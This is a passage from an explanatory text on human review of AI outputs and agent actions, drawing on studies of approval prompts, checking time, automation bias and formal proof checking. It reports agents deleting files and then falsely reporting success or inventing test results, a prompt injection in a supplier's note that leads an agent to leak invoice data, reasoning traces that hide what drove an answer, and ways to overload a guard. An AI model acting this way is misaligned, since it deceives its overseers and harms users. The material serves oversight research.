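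People seem more willing to read evidence if it is on the same screen. Warren and colleagues put two source documents beside each verdict, one click away, and 64 percent of their 208 participants opened both documents for every claim. Three never opened any. A written explanation made people somewhat less thorough. Of those who had one, 55 to 57 percent opened every document, compared with 83 percent of those without one, but they were not significantly more likely to use a wrong verdict. The researchers had removed the names of the sources, and some participants took statistics as a sign that a source was respectable. A reviewer should therefore see where a passage comes from as well as its content.

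Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, compared passages and explanations directly. They used an AI model to extract facts from three articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place and what it found, and swapped in plausible false answers so that 30 percent were wrong. Each of 162 people then judged the answers using either the full article, three passages a search program had picked from it, or an explanation from the same AI model that had produced the answers.

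| Help | Seconds per correct judgment | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 | 74% | 9% |
| Three passages | 33 | 81% | 16% |
| AI explanation | 25 | 40% | 2% |

The rejection rates are approximate, calculated from the average accuracy and acceptance that Irons and colleagues report and the share of wrong answers. People with the AI explanation were the fastest, but they missed more than half the errors. Their overall accuracy hid this because they accepted almost every answer, and so judged nearly all the right ones correctly. They judged 81 percent of all answers correctly, against 86 percent for people with the full article, a difference that was not statistically significant.

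Passages worked about as well as the full article and took less time. They may not be enough for an answer that draws on many parts of a text, such as a list of threats to a species. People did best on those answers with the full article, although its lead over the passages could be due to chance. The participants were members of the public with no stake in the data, and a professional might be less easily satisfied by an explanation.

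### The effect of an agent's action

When an agent asks for permission to act, the reviewer needs to know what the action will change. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, about agents that overwrote, deleted or leaked files, or had flaws that could lead them to do so. In 31 of the reports, an approval prompt showed the user a command but not its effect on the files. The command "python3 setup.py", for example, looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. In 80 reports, users had switched to automatic approval, a common response to approval fatigue.

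These numbers show that a user can read a prompt carefully and still have no idea what she is approving. They can't measure how often agents damage files, because they come from people who noticed a problem and wrote about it.

Zhong and colleagues built a file system that lets an agent run its commands but holds back the changes until the user accepts them. The user reviews a list of what actually happened. In one example, the list shows that a malicious script added an attacker's key to the file that controls remote access and deleted a security log. In tests on 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in 8, and the changes in the other 3 were still waiting for the user's decision. Holding back changes works for files, but nobody can take back a password that an agent has read, so the system requires the user's permission before it allows access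 to sensitive files.

A reviewer may need to see more than an accurate description of one action. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send the auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file named report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is harmless, so a reviewer who sees only this request has no reason to refuse.

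The proposed approval screen quotes the user's original restriction and shows the exact file and recipient. One statement above the buttons describes the combined consequence: the attachment was built from raw invoice rows, and the agent is about to send it to the auditor. The reviewer can open the recorded events behind the statement. The screen doesn't label the action as a violation, so she has to compare the consequence with the restriction herself.

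The researchers tested the screen on 80 volunteers, who made 12 decisions each. Half of the requests were harmful, and participants approved 55 percent of these with an ordinary prompt. Adding the exact details of the action lowered this to 43 percent, and adding the restriction and a full log of events lowered it to 33 percent. With the consequence statement, it was 24 percent. Approval of harmless requests also fell, from 92 percent with the ordinary prompt to 86 percent with the consequence statement.

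Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts, not from how the facts were presented. The log and the consequence screen contained the same facts, and with 20 people per group the difference between them is uncertain. The estimate is 7.9 percentage points, with a plausible range from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. Participants took a median of 33 seconds with the consequence screen, 39 with the log and 16 with the ordinary prompt. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, participants approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with both the log and the consequence screen.

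Participants in this test saw only correct consequence statements. In real use, a program has to work out the consequences by tracking which files the agent made from which others. Hossain and colleagues tested such a monitor separately, and it detected 107 of 120 violations. When they let it block actions, one small AI model carried out an unauthorised action in 6 of 120 harmful runs, down from 52, and another model did so in 7, down from 58. Each model also completed four fewer harmless tasks out of 120. With part of the event record missing, the monitor caught only 64 percent of the violations that depended on earlier steps. Nobody has yet tested whether reviewers would notice an incorrect consequence statement.

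### The system's own account

The monitor records an agent's actions directly instead of using the agent's description of them. This is a good approach because a system's explanation of its answer is another output of the same system and may contain the same mistake. A tool that never received the record of Mrs Marsh's £300 payment will leave the payment out of its explanation too. The rent account is independent evidence because the tool's mistake can't change it.

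Zhong and colleagues found many cases in which an agent's account of its own work was useless or misleading. Among the reports of actual harm or demonstrated attacks that made the agent's reaction clear, the agent carried on as if nothing was wrong in 68 percent, recognised the harm and apologised in 21 percent, and gave a false account in 11 percent, for example by making up test results. One agent reported "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file. After a model attacked a real software project during a test in 2026, the UK AI Security Institute found that the same model, when asked separately, often called such an attack harmful.

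Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. A reviewer can't tell from this text alone, called the reasoning trace, whether it leaves out what actually drove the answer. Researchers at Anthropic tested for such omissions in 2025 by adding hints to questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its trace only 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39 percent of the time. Both models are now old, and the rates for current ones may be different.

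Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, cite experiments in which models reached correct answers through traces that made no sense to a reader. They also point out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what seems to be a summary of the trace. Neither the summary nor the trace has to match what happened inside the model.

In one experiment, 125 high-school graduates judged DeepSeek R1's answers to problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Half the answers were wrong, and most participants could not have solved the problems themselves. Participants accepted about 53 percent of the wrong answers when they saw no explanation, 55 percent when they saw the full reasoning trace, and 58 percent when they saw a justification that another model wrote afterwards. These differences are small for groups of 25 people.

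The paper calls traces "persuasive but not informative", but this seems too strong, because people who saw the trace also accepted more of the right answers (76 percent, against 61 percent without any explanation). A trace can also give a reviewer something to check. Three of the wrong answers that Kim and colleagues used came with explanations that contradicted them. One answer was that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its explanation put Brazil's population at 213 million and South America's at 430 million. Participants relied less on answers with such contradictions. A contradiction is good evidence of an error, though not finding one is only weak evidence that the answer is right.

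### Outputs too long or difficult to read

Sometimes a reviewer has all the evidence but can't judge it, or has too much of it to check. One remedy is a critic model, a second AI model that looks for mistakes in the output. In 2024 OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to criticise computer code. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, but it also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

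A critic helps most if it points to something the reviewer can inspect, such as a line of code and an input that makes it fail. This makes checking easier. If she has to take the critic's word for it, she has a second opinion without evidence to support it.

The critic's instructions also matter. In the study by Irons and colleagues, the same model wrote the answers and the explanations, and the researchers had asked it to justify each answer. Participants were told that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct. The model sometimes objected to false answers anyway, but participants still missed most of them. Palod and colleagues showed one group arguments both for and against each answer. That group accepted 47 percent of the wrong answers, the lowest share of any group, and 68 percent of the right ones. It judged about 60 percent of all answers correctly,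 the same share as the group that saw the reasoning trace. Arguments on both sides may therefore be better where a missed error does more harm than an unnecessary rejection.

More capable models do not necessarily give reviewers better evidence. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) measures how well a model's justification helps a reader judge whether its answer is right. It sorts answers into four groups by whether the answer was right and whether a rater had judged it correctly without the justification. The score is the average of the raters' accuracy in each group when they have the justification. A rater who accepts every answer scores only 0.5, however accurate the model is.

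Among the seven models compared, the most accurate tended to have some of the lowest scores, possibly because training on human preferences makes wrong answers more convincing. The raters were themselves AI models, whose judgments agreed only moderately with those of 19 students in a smaller test. The students were slightly less accurate with justifications (81 percent correct) than without them (84 percent).

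Adding new information to the justifications helped, but rewriting them in a different style or adding expressions of doubt did not. For mathematics, Zhu and colleagues compared the model's answer with its other attempts at the same problem and wrote any disagreement into the justification. For factual questions, they added the results of an outside fact check.

In mathematics, a computer can sometimes check the whole output. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's AI, Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, and published the result on 20 November 2026. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a program can check every step. A person reading one line per second without sleeping would need more than six months to finish it.

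Computers did the main checks within a day, and Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, published his results as they came in. Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 modules compiled without errors and that the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms. The second check matters because a Lean file can introduce any statement as an axiom, including the conclusion it is supposed to prove.

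Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, so the same company's AI helped produce and test the proof. Nobody has to trust that AI, because anyone with enough computing power can repeat the checks. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof. Several independent checking programs, written in different programming languages, then accepted it.

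Using several programs mattered because a checker can have bugs too. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that people found a number of bugs in Lean's own checker and in others that year, as AI models became very good at finding them. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of finding a real proof. Breitner has not seen an agent try this without being told to, but he wrote a new checker, con-leche, that comes with a formal proof of its own correctness. Con-leche was one of the programs that accepted Alpöge's proof.

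All these checks show that the proof establishes its final statement. People still had to make sure that this statement was the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which takes a complex number and returns another. According to the hypothesis, every number at which the function equals zero, apart from −2, −4, −6 and so on, has a real part of exactly one half. If the formal version of this claim contained an error, the proof could be valid but prove the wrong theorem.

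Fortunately, the formal statement existed before the proof. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes how mathematicians had added it to Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where experts in number theory had examined it. After Alpöge's release, volunteers put the Mathlib statement in a separate file, and two programs confirmed that his theorem matched it exactly. A mathematician who wanted to know what he had proved could therefore read a short statement and the definitions behind it, and rely on computers to check the 17 million lines.

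The release also included three statements about the Dirichlet L-functions, which are relatives of the zeta function. Fewer people had examined these statements because they were new. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through them clause by clause and shows that in two of them, replacing "greater than" with "greater than or equal to" would admit zeros whose real part is 0 and make the statement false. That mistake would probably have come to light, because a false statement has no valid proof. A condition that excluded too many zeros would be more dangerous, because it would make the theorem weaker and easier to prove, and every checker would accept the proof.

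## How much time does a real inspection need?

An AI tool can write Mrs Marsh's letter in a few seconds, but the employee who checks it still has to read the records. Suppose she needs one minute to compare the sum with the rent account, two to read the housing officer's notes, four to find the court decision and see that it concerns a shop, and one to look up the mailing list and the photographer's licence. That makes eight minutes, however fast the tool writes. A housing lawyer might recognise the court decision and save most of the four minutes. If the licence were on paper in another office, the check could take all morning.

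AI scribes turn a conversation between doctor and patient into a draft clinical note, which can take longer to read than to generate. In *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, the software produced 248 notes in about ten seconds each, or 41 minutes in all. The researchers estimated that reading them would take 3.1 hours. Doctors deleted little but added a median of 50 words per note, so they also had to think about what was missing.

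### Measured checking times

Measured times vary widely, even for AI-generated medical notes alone. Physicians in an orthopaedic office took an average of 55 seconds to edit a note, according to *Eliminating Nonvalue-Added Tasks in Health Care*, which covers 68 patients. *For the record*, a review of research on AI note-writing tools, gives an average of 4.5 minutes per draft in simulations. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* reports a median of 19.2 minutes of active editing per note among 164 emergency clinicians. These figures show how long doctors spent, which may be more or less than a proper check needs.

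In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) gave 32 software practitioners four code files of about 77 lines each and up to ten minutes per file. People had written all of the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as AI-generated and tracked participants' eye movements. Participants looked at the more complex passages up to 60 percent longer when those passages were labelled as AI-generated, but did not scan them any more closely. The researchers had planted faults in the files but did not count how many each participant found, so the study does not show whether the extra time helped.

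Larger pieces of work take much longer to inspect. *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of AI models on professional tasks, reports that experts needed an average of 109 minutes to assess one output.

### The capacity calculation

An organisation can inspect everything its AI system produces only if

outputs per day × minutes per inspection ≤ reviewers × minutes each reviewer has per day

Suppose the housing association's tool writes 600 letters a day, and four reviewers have six hours each to check them. That gives them 1,440 minutes, or 2.4 minutes per letter. If a proper check takes eight minutes, they can inspect 180 letters, which is 30 percent. Inspecting all 600 would take 4,800 minutes and require 14 reviewers. These estimates are optimistic because they leave no time for breaks or for correcting mistakes.

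The four reviewers could rush through all 600 letters or check 180 properly. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, borrows a formula from search theory that helps to compare these options. If finding an error takes *k* minutes on average, the chance of finding it within *V* minutes is

1 − e^(−*V*/*k*)

If *k* is five minutes, a reviewer finds 38 percent of a letter's errors in 2.4 minutes and 80 percent in eight. Spending 2.4 minutes on every letter would therefore catch 38 percent of all errors. Checking only 180 letters properly, at eight minutes each, would catch 24 percent of all errors, because those letters are 30 percent of the total.

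The apparent advantage of rushing depends on the formula's assumption that a reviewer can find errors from the first second. If she needs two minutes to open the records, rushing catches about 8 percent of the errors and the slower method 21 percent. Rushing also tends to miss the same kinds of error every time. In 2.4 minutes the employee could check the sum and some of the notes, but she would not reach the court decision in any of the 600 letters.

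### The Cigna case

At 1.2 seconds each, Cigna's 300,000 denials took its doctors about 100 hours. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) describes an internal dashboard from the same two months that listed a "handle time" of four minutes for deciding whether to approve a treatment in advance. If a closer look at each denial had taken that long, the denials would have required 20,000 hours, or more than 60 doctors working full time for two months. Cigna shared the dashboard with just over 70 doctors, who also had other cases to decide.

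The count of denials comes from a company spreadsheet that lists how many cases each doctor handled. Former Cigna doctors told ProPublica that the numbers were denials, and Cigna did not answer detailed questions about them. In a later statement, Cigna (2023) said the software, called PxDx for "procedure to diagnosis", was "not artificial intelligence or an algorithm". The company said PxDx applied to about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, the reviews happened after treatment, and most patients paid nothing extra after a denial. It also said these denials made up less than 1 percent of all claims. These points concern how much harm the denials did, but Cigna did not dispute the 1.2-second figure in the statement.

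Cigna had a financial reason to avoid longer reviews. Former executives told ProPublica that processing a denial in the usual way could cost a few hundred dollars, about as much as many of the tests themselves. Alan Muney, who helped design PxDx, said it had been cheaper for Cigna to pay such claims. If an insurer lacks time to review claims, it can reasonably pay them, because it then bears the cost of its own mistakes, whereas denying them without review shifts that cost to patients. Cigna expected only 5 percent of those patients to appeal.

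Doctors who did open files were also under pressure to be quick. Debby Day, a Cigna medical director, told Rucker and Armstrong that she read the medical records and caught serious mistakes. For example, a nurse had recommended refusing a neck ultrasound for a patient who needed an ultrasound of an injured hip. In 2020 Cigna put Day on a plan that required her to raise her productivity score, and warned that she could lose her job. Cigna calls her a "disgruntled former employee" and says the handle times were averages, while Day says they were limits.

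Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025) reports that in March 2025 the judge dismissed their claims for denied benefits but allowed them to amend those claims, and let the suit proceed. He also agreed with Cigna that three plaintiffs had no standing to sue over PxDx, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. Another plaintiff left in August 2026 under a *Joint Stipulation* (2026), and two named plaintiffs remain.

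Later that month, both sides proposed new dates in a *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). Under the proposal, they would argue until March 2027 about whether the suit can go ahead as a class action. The trial date was 30 November 2027. A similar class action is under way in Connecticut.

### What to do when there isn't enough time

The housing association has five main options:

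| Response | In the example | What it leaves unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| More reviewers | 14 people instead of 4 | Nothing, if the new reviewers are competent |
| Fewer outputs | 180 AI letters a day | Nothing, but 420 letters need another author or are not sent |
| Random sampling | 180 letters picked at random | 420 letters, including most of the wrong ones |
| Sorting by risk | The 180 letters with the highest risk | Errors in letters that seemed safe |
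| Holding outputs | 180 letters go out and 420 wait | Nothing that goes out, but the queue keeps growing |

Holding outputs works for a busy week but not for a permanent shortage. After five days, 2,100 letters would be waiting, more than 11 days' work for the four reviewers. Some letters would also be out of date by the time anyone read them.

Sampling is good at showing that a tool makes mistakes. If a share *f* of the outputs is wrong, the chance that a random sample of *n* contains at least one error is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) use this formula in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* to plan audits of whether researchers understand the work AI does for them. To have a 99 percent chance of finding at least one failure, auditors need 17 audits if a quarter of the projects would fail, but 90 if only 5 percent would.

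Sampling does much less for the people who receive the unchecked outputs. If 3 percent of the association's letters are wrong, a sample of 180 will almost certainly include at least one of them. But the tool writes 18 wrong letters a day, and on average the sample includes only five or six, so the other 12 or 13 go out. Sampling may also fail to satisfy a law that requires a person to consider each case.

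Sorting by risk lets reviewers spend their time where an error is most likely or would do the most harm. The association might inspect all 150 letters that mention eviction, which takes 1,200 minutes, and use the remaining 240 minutes for 30 letters picked at random from the rest. The random letters are important because the sorting can be wrong. For example, a program that searches for threats would not flag a friendly reminder addressed to all 64 households.

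Companies can also hand the checking to software. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company that set out to double the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) each engineer completed. By April 2026, the number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5-fold. People reviewed 68 percent of pull requests, down from 89 percent, while automated AI reviews covered 84 percent, up from about 19 percent. The share of pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39 to 21 percent.

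He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality, as developers did not reverse a larger share of changes afterwards. This is mildly reassuring, but they note that this measure misses many defects and gradual damage to the code. People seem to review even less in public projects. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) finds no recorded review for 61 percent of 33,596 pull requests by AI agents, and visible human involvement in only 16 percent.

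### Attention as a limited budget

The capacity calculation leaves out approval fatigue by assuming that a reviewer works as well in the last minute of the day as in the first. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models what happens when the reviewer's attention declines. The paper is about a guard, a program that decides which of an agent's actions may run automatically and which need a person's approval. A guard that sends more actions for approval catches more of the dangerous ones, but it also tires the reviewer who has to judge them.

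Turan labelled 125 actions by a coding agent as safe, needing approval or forbidden. Most were deliberately difficult cases. An AI model gave each unclear action a risk score from 0 to 100, and fixed rules scored the clear ones. No threshold for sending actions to a reviewer worked well, because one low enough to catch every dangerous action also caught almost every safe one.

An AI model, instructed to play a cautious reviewer, a pragmatic one and one strict about rules, then labelled the same actions in each role. The three simulated reviewers agreed moderately, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe, while the cautious one called only 45 safe. If people disagree as much, there is no single correct standard for a guard to meet.

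In the fatigue model, a reviewer makes no mistakes for the first *C* reviews. Her reliability then falls by two percentage points with each further review until it reaches 20 percent. Turan varied how many actions the guard sent to her and calculated the share of dangerous actions that got through:

| Reviews before fatigue (*C*) | Best share of actions to send | Danger let through at the best share | Danger let through if the guard sends everything |
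|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In all three cases, sending everything for approval was worse than sending about two thirds. An attacker could exploit this by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. With *C* at 25 and a guard that sent 88 percent of routine actions for approval, 50 harmless actions gave the attack a 40 percent chance of success. When the guard sent only 26 percent, the attack failed until there were about 100 harmless actions.

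These percentages should not guide staffing. Turan says that the result follows from the assumed fatigue curve, which no one has fitted to real reviewers. All the results rest on the same 125 actions and one person's labels. But part of the argument holds even without fatigue. If the association adds 100 harmless letters to the 600, each letter gets 2.1 minutes instead of 2.4, including the dangerous ones.

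### Does checking cancel the savings?

An obvious objection is that thorough review takes back the time that AI saves. This is sometimes true. Suppose a task takes *H* minutes by hand, checking the AI's version takes *V* minutes, and a share *w* of the AI's versions is good enough to use. If the reviewer redoes the others from scratch, the average time is *V* + (1 − *w*) × *H*, ignoring the short time the AI needs. This is less than *H* only if

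*V* < *w* × *H*

If a rent letter takes 20 minutes to write by hand, an AI draft takes eight minutes to check, and nine in ten drafts are usable, the association spends ten minutes per letter on average, half the time it spent before. If an experienced officer can write the letter in eight minutes, checking a draft saves no time. The saving depends largely on what makes the task slow, because checking repeats the work of looking up facts but not the work of writing. An AI draft therefore saves little time on a short letter full of facts.

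*GDPval* uses almost the same formula. When OpenAI announced the test, it said that AI models could do the tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts. With an expert reviewing each output and redoing the failures, the speedup for GPT-5, a model from 2025, was only 1.12 to 1.39 times. Lijo calculates that review time alone would limit the speedup to 3.6 times even if every output were perfect. Newer models should need fewer repairs, but they can't exceed this limit unless checking also becomes faster.

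The evidence on whether AI saves time on clinical notes is mixed. The orthopaedic physicians took 81 seconds to write a note themselves, 26 seconds longer than they took to edit the AI's version. The emergency clinicians saved no significant editing time. *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* found that documentation took 69 percent less time with AI scribes in simulated primary care, although the visits were not significantly shorter. In everyday practice, AI scribes seem to save a modest amount of time. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* cites a study of 8,581 clinicians in which those who adopted AI scribes spent 16 fewer minutes on documentation per eight scheduled hours.

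Some apparent savings come from skipping the check. Lijo imagines two analysts who use AI for a brief that takes 90 minutes by hand. One checks the draft, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other likes the draft, skips the check and finishes in six minutes, but someone will have to deal with the wrong figures later. A tool that saves 18 minutes per task and lets through three extra errors per hundred tasks is worth using only if each error takes less than 600 minutes to put right. This calculation has to include the time and money lost by people outside the organisation, such as a patient with a wrong bill.

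Lijo's model also gives the point at which checking stops being worthwhile. Suppose again that finding an error takes five minutes on average, and that repairing it takes ten minutes before release but 600 afterwards. If one draft in ten is wrong, the reviewer should spend about 12 minutes on each. If one in a hundred is wrong, she should spend less than one minute on each, and if fewer than 0.85 percent are wrong, she should not check at all.

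To be 95 percent confident that the error rate is this low, an organisation needs to check 352 drafts in a row without finding an error. The association's four reviewers could check that many in two days, but if 3 percent of the letters are wrong, they will almost certainly find an error before they reach 352.

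## Why do careful reviewers still miss AI errors?

A reviewer can have the right evidence and enough time and still approve a wrong answer. Suppose the employee reads "£1,860" in Mrs Marsh's letter and then opens the rent account. She finds three charges of £620, sees that they add up to £1,860, and closes the account before she reaches the £300 payment. If she had worked out the debt before reading the letter, she would probably have read every line of the account.

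This is an example of automation bias, which affects conscientious people too because it grows out of habits that usually serve them well.

### How automation bias works

One of these habits is anchoring. People who see an answer before forming their own tend to start from it, look for reasons it might be right, and adjust it too little. The employee checked the rent account, but only to see whether £1,860 was possible.

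People also search less when software does some of the searching. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, describes an experiment in which viewers' eyes travelled a significantly shorter distance across colonoscopy videos when software was marking possible growths. This saves effort if the software marks every growth, but it makes viewers less likely to look at any growth the software misses.

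Experience with a good tool makes both habits stronger. Suppose a reviewer starts with no idea how often a tool is wrong, and the first *n* answers she checks are all right. By a rule of the French mathematician Laplace, she should then expect the next answer to be wrong with probability

1 / (*n* + 2)

Her estimate of the tool's error rate is about 8 percent after ten right answers and 1 percent after a hundred. The expected benefit of a check shrinks at the same rate, so eventually she can reasonably decide that most checks are a waste of time. But once she checks less, she misses mistakes and counts them as right answers, so her estimate keeps falling even if the tool is getting worse.

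Some reviewers notice an error but still let it through. The EDPS points out that they may fear the consequences of overriding a system that later proves right, or feel unqualified to challenge it when the data is specialised.

Reviewers can make the same mistakes when they believe the advice comes from a person. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI in medical diagnosis, cites an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, attributed to either an AI system or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases.

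### Wrong suggestions and missing ones

Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. The employee can accept something wrong in the letter, such as the £1,860, or overlook something the tool left out, such as the payment plan.

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, *Radiology*, 2023) describes a well-known experiment on accepting wrong suggestions. In it, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) and put each into a standard category for how suspicious it looked. Each image came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

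| Radiologists' experience | Images rated correctly with a right suggestion | Images rated correctly with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped considerably, but even the very experienced radiologists misread more than half of the images when the suggestion was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were also significantly more likely than the others to follow a suggestion that overstated how suspicious an image was.

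These figures are a poor guide to how often radiologists go wrong in practice. As Sánchez notes, the AI was simulated, its 30 percent error rate was far above that of systems in clinical use, and no patient depended on the result. By Laplace's rule, a radiologist who had only the ten correct suggestions to go on would have expected errors in about 8 percent of the rest. The table also compares right suggestions with wrong ones, so the gap includes both the help from good advice and the harm from bad advice.

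A smaller eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews does compare reading with and without AI. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases both ways. For cancers the AI failed to mark, their median detection rate was 71 percent when they worked alone and 39 percent when they had the AI's marks. The size of the drop is uncertain because the study had so few readers and its test deliberately included many AI errors. But the result is worrying, because readers have no mark to question when the AI misses a cancer.

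### When the AI gets worse

An AI tool that was reliable last month may not be reliable today, for example because a hospital has bought new equipment. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026), published in npj Digital Medicine in November, tested whether doctors would notice such a change. In the trial, 48 participants classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI system. The paper calls all the participants physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students.

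The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96 percent accurate in earlier tests. They then edited its answers so that it was right about nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, they added another clue by showing a picture of a different recording's sound.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81 percent in the first block to 58 percent in the last. In the first block, they were less accurate than the AI they were supposed to check. In later blocks, they were more accurate than the AI, so they caught some of its errors, but they were less accurate than participants were before seeing its answer.

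Only six of the 48 said afterwards that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 did. On a five-point scale, average trust in the AI fell only from 3.4 to 3.0.

The last block is an extreme case. If a tool always gives the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question, anyone who notices can do the opposite. Real failures are usually subtler, which might make them less harmful but harder to spot. Participants also had only a recording and a few facts about the patient, while a doctor on a ward could examine the patient or order another test.

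Doctors on real wards have also missed a tool's failures. Sánchez describes the Epic Sepsis Model, software that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals used it before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two thirds of the sepsis cases, and about 88 percent of its alerts were false alarms. A doctor might have guessed the false alarm rate from her own shifts, but she could hardly have guessed the share of missed cases, because the software gave no alert for those patients.

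### Judging first and seeing the AI's answer second

If reviewers anchor on the AI's answer, one remedy is to make them commit to their own before they see it. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which means designing a task so that people have to think about it. In 2021 Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three such designs on 199 people whose task was to reduce the carbohydrates in meals. Participants decided first, waited for the AI's suggestion, or saw it only if they asked. They followed fewer wrong suggestions than people who simply received the AI's answer with an explanation. But they liked the most effective designs least, and the benefit was greater for people who enjoy demanding thinking.

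Schlicker and colleagues expected a similar benefit, so they had half of their participants classify each heart sound before seeing the AI's answer, then let them change their own. Overall, this did not make them more accurate. In the last block they were 52 percent accurate, compared with 65 percent for those who saw the AI's answer first. Half of the recordings were normal, so guessing at random would have given about 50 percent.

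This is good evidence that judging first is not a reliable safeguard, but weaker evidence that it does harm, because each group had only 24 people and their scores varied widely. Based on the reported averages and spreads, the difference in the last block could plausibly be anywhere from 27 points worse to 2 points better.

Why would people abandon a correct answer they had just given? Suppose a participant is right 75 percent of the time and believes that the AI is right 96 percent of the time, as the researchers told her. Suppose also that their mistakes are unrelated. If they disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right, and the chance that it is she is

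(0.75 × 0.04) / (0.75 × 0.04 + 0.25 × 0.96) = 0.03 / 0.27

or one in nine. On the information she has, she should give way every time. If she knew that the AI was now right only half the time, she should keep her own answer, which would be the right one in three disagreements out of four. Judging first gives her an independent opinion, but not a reason to prefer it to the AI's.

In the last block, the AI contradicted every correct first answer and agreed with every mistake, so changing an answer to match the AI's could only introduce an error. The people who judged first also became less confident in their first answers as the trial went on, although those answers did not become significantly less accurate. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that these participants doubted themselves rather than the AI. This might explain why they did worse than the other group, which never saw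 the AI contradict an answer already given.

The tasks may also explain why the two studies had different results. Someone choosing food can use general knowledge to judge a suggestion, while a participant who disagreed with a suggestion about a heart sound could do little except listen again. More thought doesn't help much if the reviewer can't tell a murmur from a normal beat. According to Sánchez, gaps in knowledge contribute about as much to diagnostic errors as biases do, and attempts to remove biases alone have had inconsistent results. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) cites a 2014 trial in which cognitive forcing failed to reduce diagnostic errors by medical students.

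General training about AI doesn't seem to be enough either. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI received advice from a language model on six cases. The researchers put serious errors into the advice on three of the cases for half of the physicians, who then reasoned less accurately than the others. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have helped somewhat.

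Having reviewers judge a case before they see the AI's answer is useful even if they then defer to the AI. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, recommend it partly because it leaves a record. If a reviewer is right 75 percent of the time and her mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, her first answers agree with an AI that is 90 percent accurate in 70 percent of cases. If the AI's accuracy falls to 50 percent, they agree in half of cases, and if it falls to zero, in a quarter. A program that counts agreements could detect such a fall even if the reviewer always defers in the end. The organisation could also send disagreements to someone who can gather more evidence, instead of asking the same reviewer to think again.

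### Whether people and AI do better together

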